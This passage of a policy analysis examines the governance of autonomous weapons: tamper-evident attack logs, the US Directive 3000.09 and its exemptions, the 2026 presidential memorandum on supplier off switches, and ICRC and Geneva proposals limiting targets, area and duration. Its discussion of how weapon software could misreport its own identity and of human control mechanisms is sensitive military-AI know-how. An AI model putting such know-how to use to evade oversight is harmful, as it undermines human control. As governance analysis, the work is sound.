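Inspectors would still have to visit military bases and examine consoles. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons faces severe political challenges. But Altmann had argued again in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that secure records can help prove human control. Around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft at the time.

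Governments may also want to destroy old recordings. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log whose owner can erase the contents of old entries while the chain of digests still verifies. A treaty would have to forbid such erasure for as long as an inquiry was possible.

### Weapons that burn or fall into enemy hands

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, but the box on the console survives, which is a strong reason to have both. The drone could also send digests home during the flight, since each takes only 32 bytes. If the only copy of a record burned with the drone, the digest would prove that the record existed but reveal nothing about its content. For a drone without a radio link, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, the only surviving records are those its operators sealed before launch.

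An enemy who captures a drone may extract the key that seals its log and use it to alter earlier entries. Nitro prevents this by replacing the key after every entry and overwriting the old one. An enemy who captures the drone at 15:00 gets only the latest key and cannot reseal an altered entry from 14:32. The auditor has the original secret and can recalculate every key in turn from it. But entries made after the capture are worthless as evidence, so the armed force needs to report when it lost control of the drone.

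### Software that changes between missions

A state could load autonomous software after passing an inspection. The 2013 proposal would detect this only through its effects, for instance if the weapon fired without a matching order. A better record would include a digest of the software used in each attack, as in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Like AULA's registry, this would reveal any change to the program since its legal review.

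The software must not calculate this digest itself, because an unapproved program could report the digest of the approved one. A weapon would need something similar to Omega, in which protected hardware and a small trusted program measure the other components as they load, then sign the result.

If the approved program already contains an autonomous mode, switching it on may not change the program's digest, so the sealed record should also include the settings. The method works better for software that stays fixed during a mission than for software that keeps learning, which would need a new digest after every change.

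### Commanders who sign without judging

According to Zhao, an audit can never establish what an approver understood, however good the records are. A commander also cannot fully meet the legal duty to verify a target by signing an authorisation before launch. Sari (2026) divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the particular person or object. The duty therefore lasts until somebody or something has identified the actual target.

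Gubrud and Altmann respond by requiring that, for each attack, the commander have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and hold fire otherwise. The operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. Investigators can then use a recording of the screen to judge whether the information was good enough.

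Such records are better at exposing carelessness than at proving care, because an officer who paused for two minutes before approving an attack might have been thinking carefully or taking a phone call. If the screen showed a blurred shape for two seconds before the order, the commander could not have met the standard. Patterns across many attacks would reveal more. An officer who approved 200 attacks after three seconds each was almost certainly not examining the targets.

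## The US directive: who may authorise which kinds of autonomous weapon

The sealed records Gubrud and Altmann proposed would need a treaty, but the United States already has its own rules in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets design requirements for autonomous weapons and determines which of them need approval from senior Pentagon officials. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

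The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrects a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who thought that a person had to authorise every engagement. The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

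### When and where an attack must end

The directive's most concrete rule is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only the time, and Human Rights Watch considers the new area limit an improvement.

Both limits reduce the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose the radar-hunting drone from the first example searches an area of 200 square kilometres with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its software mistakes one vehicle in 1,000 for a radar. It would make 0.4 false identifications on average, and 1.6 over an area four times as large. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested a small munition that searched for its own targets, but never fielded it. In his monograph for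 the Army War College, Deveraux quotes a former deputy defence secretary explaining that leaders feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or on longer missions.

The word "complete" makes the rule stricter than the time check in the first example. That drone's authority ended at 16:00, and its policy engine compared this with the time of the request. A request at 15:58 would pass, but if the missile took three minutes to arrive, the attack would end at 16:01. To comply, the engine would have to add the flight time and refuse any request after 15:57, or the missile would need a way to break off the attack.

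The Pentagon relies on testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way. The 2012 directive used the stronger word "ensure", and Human Rights Watch objects to the change. The new wording is more accurate, since no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave, but the directive doesn't specify what failure rate would be acceptable. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 500, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1,500 trials without a failure, while ruling out one above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

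The 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage as well as attacks on the wrong target. The group also fears that the definition no longer covers harm to things nearby, but this criticism is weaker because it considers only the first part of the text, which is all the group quotes.

### What happens when the link is lost

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required designers to make sure that such a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing its own targets if communications failed. The 2023 version has no such clause.

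The new clause has a similar effect indirectly, because a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. A drone with a backup mode that picks targets whenever the enemy jams its radio would therefore count as an autonomous weapon and need the review. The new clause is less clear about faults than about deliberate backup modes, because it depends on what the designers intended, whereas the old clause required a design that prevented the weapon from switching to autonomous operation.

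For a weapon approved as autonomous, losing the link changes less. If the radar hunter loses contact at 14:20, it can go on attacking radars inside its rectangle until 16:00. It must stop or ask its operator only when it is about to exceed a limit, and without a link it can only stop. The directive requires a weapon that cannot get new guidance only to end the engagement, although Deveraux reads it as requiring the weapon to destroy itself or return to base. Under the text, a drone might comply by circling over a town, still armed. AULA's call-home clause, which puts a time limit on lost contact, would be safer.

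Operator-supervised weapons, such as Patriot, must allow an operator to intervene even when the weapon fails, and the directive's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. This suggests that a remote missile defence counts as supervised only if the operator can still stop it after the main link goes down, perhaps through a second link. It would have been better to state this outright.

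### Which rules a machine has to enforce

Most of the directive consists of duties for people. The table sorts its main requirements by who or what has to carry them out.

| Requirement | Carried out by |
|---|---|
| End the attack or ask the operator if limits on time or area cannot be met | The weapon |
| Resist tampering and cyberattack | The weapon's hardware and software |
| Let trained operators switch functions on and off | The weapon's controls and the operator |
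| Leave room for appropriate human judgment | Designers, with senior officials checking |
| Use technology that staff can audit and explain | Designers |
| Use the weapon only in ways its approval or exemption covers | Commanders |

Only the first row requires the weapon itself to stop an attack, and the designer may put that limit inside the targeting software instead of a separate policy engine. The second row comes close to Anderson's condition that nothing may tamper with the guard, but the directive requires only "appropriate" protection.

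The last row matters most for the choice of targets. No clause requires a machine to refuse any type of target. A gun the Pentagon approved for shooting down drones need not have anything to stop someone setting it to fire at people. The directive instead requires regional and other senior commanders to make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in this way without approval. A hard exclusion in a policy engine would build this limit into the weapon.

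The clause on auditing requires the technology and its data sources to be open to audit, but it does not require the weapon to keep a tamper-evident record of each attack, or any record of who authorised it. Deveraux doubts that designers can always make machine learning explainable, and expects a shift towards audits after the event. He also quotes his institute's director, Anthony Pfaff, who thinks explainability probably matters more than accuracy for trust, because it lets commanders judge the risk and adjust their controls. A separate policy engine would provide some of the explainability Pfaff wants, because anyone could read which of six checks a request passed, even if nobody could explain why a network labelled a truck as a radar.

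A newer Pentagon instruction on software, in effect since September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and requires projects to record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This would help an investigator find out how a faulty engine came to be written, but it would not show what the engine approved on a particular day.

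Before fielding the weapon, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but making a program easier to change also makes it easier to remove a limit from it, which is another reason to keep the limits in a separate component.

### How the exemptions sort weapons

The directive requires a senior review for autonomous weapons unless one of its exemptions applies. The exemptions depend on what a weapon is meant to attack, what it protects and whether someone supervises it. These invented examples show how they work:

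| Weapon and its intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks one tank an operator has picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking its crewed ship | No | Defends a crewed vessel against equipment |
| Supervised interceptors that protect an uncrewed boat from drones | No | Defends an uncrewed vessel against equipment |
| An unsupervised jammer that disables enemy radios | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
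| A drone that searches an area for any air-defence radar | Yes | The operator has picked a class, not a particular target |
| A supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The targets are people |

The fifth row shows why class-specific authorisation matters so much in US policy. If an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, the weapon remains semi-autonomous. The directive states that a general class, or even one model of tank, is not a specific group. A weapon permitted to attack "radars in this rectangle until 16:00" is therefore autonomous, and none of the last three exemptions from review covers a weapon sent out to search for targets. Patriot and Aegis can fire at a class of target without this review because they are supervised defences against fast or massed attacks.

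The same missile can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. The directive treats a homing missile as semi-autonomous if its users follow tactics that make it likely that its seeker will detect only the selected target. Deveraux describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk from the 1980s that flew towards a ship beyond the horizon and then searched a wide area for it. Such a missile would probably find the right ship in an empty sea, but in a busy strait it would be selecting from many ships.

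The defensive exemptions cover "materiel", meaning equipment. The 2012 directive made the same distinction by excluding weapons that selected "humans as targets" from the exemptions. Neither version bans weapons that target people, but both require them to go through the review. Human Rights Watch complains that the distinction serves mainly to loosen the rules for everything else. The distinction also protects people less than it appears to, because a crewed aircraft apparently counts as equipment. A supervised defence that can shoot down pilots may therefore be exempt, even though one that can shoot a soldier on foot is not.

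The 2023 version also widened the exemptions. They used to cover only weapons defending crewed installations and onboard weapons defending crewed vehicles. They now also cover weapons placed some distance from what they protect, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. The second addition is harder to justify, because the case for letting a machine fire first is strongest when lives depend on it. A drone boat can be replaced, but weapons defending it could kill the crew of a fishing boat misidentified as an attacker.

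### Six signatures, or a waiver

The review requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they verify the limits on time and area, the test plans or results, and the legal review. Before development, they also verify that the design and planned use account for risks to things other than the target.

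Officials approve a kind of weapon for a kind of use, and commanders then decide on the missions. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This test is hard to apply to aircraft that can swap mission software in flight. Requiring six signatures for each of 36 software versions a year would stall the review process, but with no new reviews the approval would soon no longer match the weapon. A working group advises on borderline cases when a military service asks.

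In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The waiver has no expiry date and does not require a review afterwards. The design rules still apply, so the weapon must be able to end an attack that goes outside its limits, but the senior officials need not have checked that it can. The 2012 version explicitly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The current version drops that wording, but another clause still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews, so the practical difference may be small.

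Outsiders cannot tell how well the directive works. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. When the group asked again in 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, thinks the revision made the policy clearer without changing much of its substance. She is right about the text, but a clear procedure is a weak public safeguard if outsiders cannot learn whether a given weapon passed, was exempt or got a waiver.

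### Deveraux's rules for commanders

Deveraux argues that the directive gives plenty of guidance to people who develop weapons but very little to those who use them. He notes that the word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. His framework, published in January 2026, would add rules on operator training, who may release a weapon, what it may attack and what happens when something goes wrong.

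Release authority would vary by theatre and type of weapon, as it already does for some Army missiles and for mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion might control less controversial ones. Deveraux opposes keeping the decision with the defence secretary or a regional commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that hardly anyone could use. He thinks a trained and certified staff already exercises the human judgment the directive requires when it plans a lawful attack.

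For each mission, the staff would fill in a checklist covering:

- flight paths, attack areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact
- the types of target allowed in each phase of the operation
- the tactical reason for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications or a lack of air support

A policy engine could enforce the first two entries almost as written. The third needs people to answer it, and it is useful because it requires staff to explain why a weapon under closer control would not be adequate.

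Deveraux would also let the Pentagon forbid attacks on certain types of target, such as people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. He grants that the reverse approach, a short list of permitted targets such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, would answer the most pressing international concerns, but he rejects it because it would make the weapons much less useful. Planners in Washington cannot foresee every situation, and a list of bans leaves commanders free to judge the rest.

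The people who write a list of bans cannot foresee everything either. A fishing boat is neither a person nor a wheeled vehicle, so Deveraux's example bans would let a commander send drones to attack small boats along a coast. A short list of permitted targets would have ruled this out even if nobody had thought of fishing boats.

His scenarios show how quickly the bans might erode. In one, drones watch a supply road and may attack any group of three or more vehicles, or anything they identify as a bulk fuel system. Supply trucks and fuel tankers usually have wheels, and three aid lorries would meet the first condition. In another, a swarm of small drones protects troops from enemy aircraft, and the operator may stop supervising it if the unit is about to be overrun. Because of that option, the swarm would not qualify for the exemption for supervised defences, and the Pentagon would have to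 put it through the full review before anyone fielded it.

The two approaches can work at different levels. National policy could contain the bans, while the engine on each weapon applied default deny, blocking every class not on the list a commander had signed for that mission. Deveraux's checklist already includes an item for such a list. Commanders would keep most of the flexibility he wants, and the national bans would matter only when a commander listed a banned class.

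When a weapon attacks something its users did not intend, Deveraux wants an investigation by technical experts and possibly a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety. These measures would fill the largest gap in the directive's provisions on records. They would depend on somebody noticing the mistake, and he expects many strikes deep in enemy territory to go unobserved.

### The June 2026 memorandum

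On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI throughout defence and intelligence. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires an annual review of the directive. Previously, a version could last up to ten years. The update must fit the memorandum's wider policy and ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

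The deadline passed on 3 September, but no public text of an update had turned up by early December. It is unclear whether the department has finished one or what it changes, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

The memorandum does not order any change to the exemptions, the waiver or the phrase about human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated but not replaced. Even small edits to them could have large effects. For example, if a class of targets counted as a "specific target group", the radar-hunting drone would be reclassified as semi-autonomous and no longer need a review.

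Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from governing AI cautiously to adopting it quickly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees an attempt to have both speed and safeguards. The memorandum partly supports his view because it requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and orders standard methods for testing them.

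The Pentagon has since favoured speed. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, many of which probably fall under the defensive exemptions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, and officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, but the article mentions no such duty for those who approve one. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons, and delays do lead to deaths when drones are attacking a base. But if officials have to explain only their refusals, they will tend to approve requests when they are tired.

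Two days later Hegseth began Project Agincourt, which made one Pentagon office the centre for autonomous systems and started work on an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that further guidance followed two months later. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*), so the organisation that wanted a weapon would also judge whether it was ready.

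### Anthropic and the power to switch a weapon off

The memorandum followed a dispute about who may limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign threats. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that by June Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Nguyen writes that the Pentagon had demanded to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and turned to other suppliers.

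A supplier has a reasonable claim to set some limits. It knows how it trained and tested its model, so it may recognise earlier than a customer that the model is unfit for choosing targets. It can decline to sell something it believes will kill the wrong people, as the maker of any other component might. Because the Pentagon's review is confidential and can be waived, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks the public hears about.

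The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight within the law. A company does not see the mission or the intelligence behind it, and voters cannot remove its managers. Soldiers who have planned around a system could die if its maker withdrew it during an operation. A supplier's ban also has limited effect, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that does not impose one.

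The memorandum settles part of this in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen reads the approval clause as covering disabling too. On a stricter reading it covers only modification, and even an off switch that the government had agreed to would be forbidden. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. These conditions are currently tighter than those on the waiver in Directive 3000.09, which allows officials to field an autonomous weapon without senior review.

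The ban on supplier off switches makes sense for weapons in the field. If a company can disable weapons remotely, an enemy could steal the key, and one stolen key might disarm a whole fleet. Under AULA, for example, the armed force rather than its contractor would have to hold the key that revokes permissions. The ban need not affect limits that a supplier builds in before delivery. If a company ships a drone with a Pentagon-approved block on targeting hospitals, it keeps no control over the drone afterwards.

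Somebody in government still has to be able to stop the weapon. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Commanders are well placed to hold this power, and to set the area, hours and target classes for a mission, because they know the situation and answer for the result. They are a poor choice to decide whether to lift a ban, because the officer who most wants it lifted is the one whose troops are under fire. That officer may also be relying on the same wrong information as the weapon, as the Patriot crews were in 2003.

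Nguyen would have Congress write the revised weapons rules into law once they appear, along with the means of checking them. A statute is harder to rewrite than a directive, which a president can reopen with a single memorandum. But Congress is slow and cannot judge individual cases, such as whether a particular warehouse is still a museum. A permanent, independent office could do that, with its own staff and a duty to report to Congress. The director of operational test and evaluation already judges whether weapons under the director's oversight meet their testing standards, so the Senate's plan to give a new command its own test authority looks like a step in the wrong direction.

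An outside office would sometimes act too late. If it took six hours to remove a ruined museum from the list, troops taking fire from the building would have to rely on weapons that a person aims. That delay is tolerable because the exclusion applies only to the autonomous weapon, so artillery and piloted aircraft remain available. A delay would do much more harm in missile defence, where there may be no slower alternative. The office should therefore control exclusions for weapons that seek out targets, while the crews of supervised defences control their own.

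Engineers could build this division of authority with tools like AULA's signed instruments. The office would sign the bans, commanders could add limits but not remove any, and the supplier would document where its software fails. The government would hold every key, as the memorandum requires.

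## The Geneva negotiations: limits on target types, area and duration

The US directive binds only that country's defence department, but governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing international limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a rule. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group settled on elements of a possible agreement, and in November the parties gave themselves two more years to develop the agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, has proposed limits that a policy engine could partly enforce.

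### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, calls for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, a treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also keep them away from civilians and require that people can supervise them and switch them off.

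Limits on target types, area and duration are meant to help a commander who does not know in advance what will trigger the weapon. Before activating it, the commander has to be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. Each limit reduces the number of possible strikes to consider. According to the ICRC, armed forces already work roughly this way, using most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships where there are no civilians.

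The ban on unpredictable weapons is aimed at software that keeps learning after activation and at swarms that behave in ways nobody designed. The ICRC compares using such weapons to firing blind. The comparison is convincing for software that changes during an attack, but the demand for explanation also affects software that stays fixed. Nobody can fully explain why a trained network labels one image as a tank, though tests can measure how often it is wrong in given conditions. Depending on how states read "sufficiently", the ban could cover a few unusual weapons or most weapons that use modern image recognition.

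The limit on target types depends on why an object legally counts as a military objective. Some objects, such as tanks, are military objectives by nature. Others qualify because of their location, use or intended use, such as a hotel where an army houses troops. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on military objectives by nature, because the status of the others can change between the weapon's activation and its strike, for example when a bus that was carrying soldiers returns to carrying commuters.

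An object's military use can end while a weapon is still searching for it, which is also a reason to limit duration. Suppose an army has borrowed a fleet of trucks and every 15 minutes returns 5 per cent of those it still has. Of the trucks in military use when a drone is launched, 95 per cent are still in military use after 15 minutes, 66 per cent after two hours and fewer than 1 per cent after a day. Perfect recognition would not help, because the trucks look the same after the army returns them. The percentage would hardly fall for tanks.

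Limits on area and on the number of strikes reduce the harm from mistakes, as in the example of the radar-hunting drone. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent for capping strikes. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon holds fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to attack a single object.

People are the hardest targets to classify because their legal status can change in seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. States disagree on the meaning of a white flag, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk. Legal protection can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy can lose that protection during the theft. Better image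 recognition may eventually help weapons recognize surrender, but it cannot determine a thief's motive.

### The target profile as something to regulate

In the 2019 Article 36 paper that set out the idea of target profiles, Richard Moyes had proposed them as a basis for writing such limits into law. States could ban some kinds of profile, such as those that represent people, and set conditions for the rest. They would not have to define artificial intelligence, because the same rule would apply whether a weapon uses a pressure plate or a neural network.

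The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines already defines a weapon by what sets it off, though it doesn't use the term "target profile". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) borrows that definition for its proposed ban, which would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way.

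Rules about target profiles work best for simple sensors, because nobody can list every image that a neural network will classify as a tank. Such rules therefore have to apply to what the weapon responds to in tests, whatever its makers call the profile.

### From the 2023 report to the 2026 elements

The 2023 report of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva already asked states to limit, where necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises. Under this wording, each state could decide when a limit was necessary and how strict to make it.

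For a time the experts seemed ready to go further. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), had a clause on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. According to the ICRC, another clause restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but it had been dropped by July 2026. In August the ICRC asked the experts to restore it.

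The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September. The day before, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, went through his latest changes. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, he describes one paragraph on human control as "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", with clarifications to make it operational. This was probably the paragraph on target types and area, since the 2023 report had covered the same limits. If so, that part changed little in three years. He had also deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

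In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his summary of the adopted elements covers a definition, existing law, human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. It does not mention limiting targets to military objectives by nature or banning the targeting of people. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

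France listed unresolved issues, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. This gap is serious for any machine-enforced limit, because a limit on where a weapon may attack restricts very little if the software can change it.

The main advance was the definition of an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair distinguishes, almost as Directive 3000.09 does, between a specific group of targets that people have selected and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. But the directive relies partly on what a weapon's makers intend, whereas the chair told the experts: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." On that reading, a drone with an autonomous mode counts as an autonomous weapon even if nobody plans to switch the mode on.

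### The November decision

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the November conference to open treaty negotiations. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them.

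The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The parties will "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. In Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He expects it to become clear over the two years which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

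The main states had set out their positions in September, after the experts finished:

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | More work on how existing law applies, over several years and with technical subgroups |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Supports developing rules, under a mandate acceptable to all |
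| India | More discussion, without stigmatising the technology or impeding research |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate within the CCW that can command broad support |
| France | Open to negotiations, but willing to accept another mandate |
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol |

Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Some of them may do so, but that is not an argument against most of the proposed limits. The ICRC's rules, for example, would still allow a seeker that hits radars more accurately. The ICRC points out that earlier bans on anti-personnel weapons did not stop the development of similar weapons against equipment, such as anti-vehicle mines.

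The ICRC accepts that a rigorous legal review under existing law should already lead a state to many of these limits. But states disagree about what the law requires, and each reviews its own weapons. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the ICRC argued at the experts' March session that the text had to do more than restate existing law. With a shared list of permitted targets, an army would at least know what to expect of another's drones.

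The US delegation had a stronger objection. It wanted time to work out when a modified weapon needs a new review, which is a problem for aircraft that can change mission software in flight. It also proposed that states exchange information on how they apply the law. Both would be useful, but neither is a reason to avoid negotiating, since technical groups can work on the details while diplomats draft the text.

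CCW states have settled such details before. The technical annex to the convention's 1996 mines protocol caps failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A mechanism in each mine enforces this limit on duration. Neither the ICRC's proposals nor Directive 3000.09 gives a comparable number for autonomous weapons.

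Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW to avoid its consensus rule, as most states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. India, South Korea and South Africa warned against splitting the talks. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the largest makers of these weapons. It could still influence what they sell, because countries that joined could only buy drones with the required limits.

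### Whether a class can be "a specific military objective"

International humanitarian law forbids attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective". A commander who permits attacks on any air-defence radar inside a rectangular area has specified a type of target and an area, but not a particular radar.

The law on mines offers some support for treating this as lawful. An army that lays anti-vehicle mines does not know which vehicle will set one off, yet the law restricts such mines but does not ban them. If everything that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target, it makes no difference to civilians which target the weapon finds first.

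On the other hand, an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and those circumstances can't be assessed for a whole class of objects. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of these rules, also forbids bombarding a town by treating several clearly separate military objectives in it as one. It would be strange if a commander could avoid that rule by specifying a class of targets instead of an area. The ICRC quotes an International Law Association study group, which warned that sweeping advance classification "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

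The ICRC holds that each object the weapon selects and strikes is the target of a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander is therefore attacking particular objects, and the class only describes them. This seems the best reading. Under it, a commander may lawfully authorise attacks on a class of object when everything likely to match the class in the area and period of operation would be a lawful target. A commander could authorise attacks on air-defence radars in an empty desert, for example, but not on trucks near a town. The ICRC also accepts that a commander weighing the military advantage of destroying several radars may treat them as one composite objective, such as an air-defence system.

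No weapon could meet a standard that literally covers "any and all possible strikes", because every classifier makes some mistakes. The ICRC softens the standard by asking commanders to account for reasonably foreseeable changes. States would still have to agree on how much error is tolerable.

### Sari's argument about the object actually attacked

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees with the ICRC about when a commander's duties end. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon will strike. When an operator launches a weapon against a class of targets, the specific person or object is still unknown, so nobody can complete the verification at that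 point.

The proportionality assessment can't be complete at launch either, because a commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only for a verified military objective.

The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments and, because by definition nobody intervenes after activation, must make them beforehand. This explains when people can act, but it does not show that the law requires nothing after activation. Sari's reading is closer to the treaty, which refers to verifying the objectives to be attacked.

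The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. This answers the possible objection that the duty covers only what is feasible, and that nothing more is feasible once a drone is out of contact. The ICRC also accepts that the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues while the attack is under way, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

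If Sari is right, permitting targets by class is not enough. The engine in the first example would also have to verify the object itself, by requiring fresh evidence about it, such as confirmation from a separate radar receiver, and refusing the attack without it. That might be enough for a radar, but no sensor reading would establish which side was using a borrowed truck.

Sari's argument therefore strengthens the case for the ICRC's limit on target types. If the permitted classes are military by nature, people can make most of the legal judgement before launch, leaving mainly the question of whether a target belongs to one of those classes. But the machine would then do part of the verification, and the ICRC insists that people cannot delegate legal determinations to it. The ICRC also warns that technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions, so a commander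 could not cite the engine as a defence.

### Turning each limit into a machine check

Some of the proposed limits translate into code almost directly, while others leave most of the work to people.

| Proposed limit | What an engine could test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The target and the reach of the explosion lie inside a signed boundary | The position is wrong |
| Duration | The strike will finish before the permission expires | The target's status changes sooner |
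| Scale | A counter has not reached its maximum | One missile destroys several things |
| Military objectives by nature | The class is on a signed list | The label is wrong, or the object is no longer in military use |
| No targeting of people | No profile on the list represents people | People are inside or beside the object |
| No civilians present | A survey of the area is recent enough | Civilians have arrived since |
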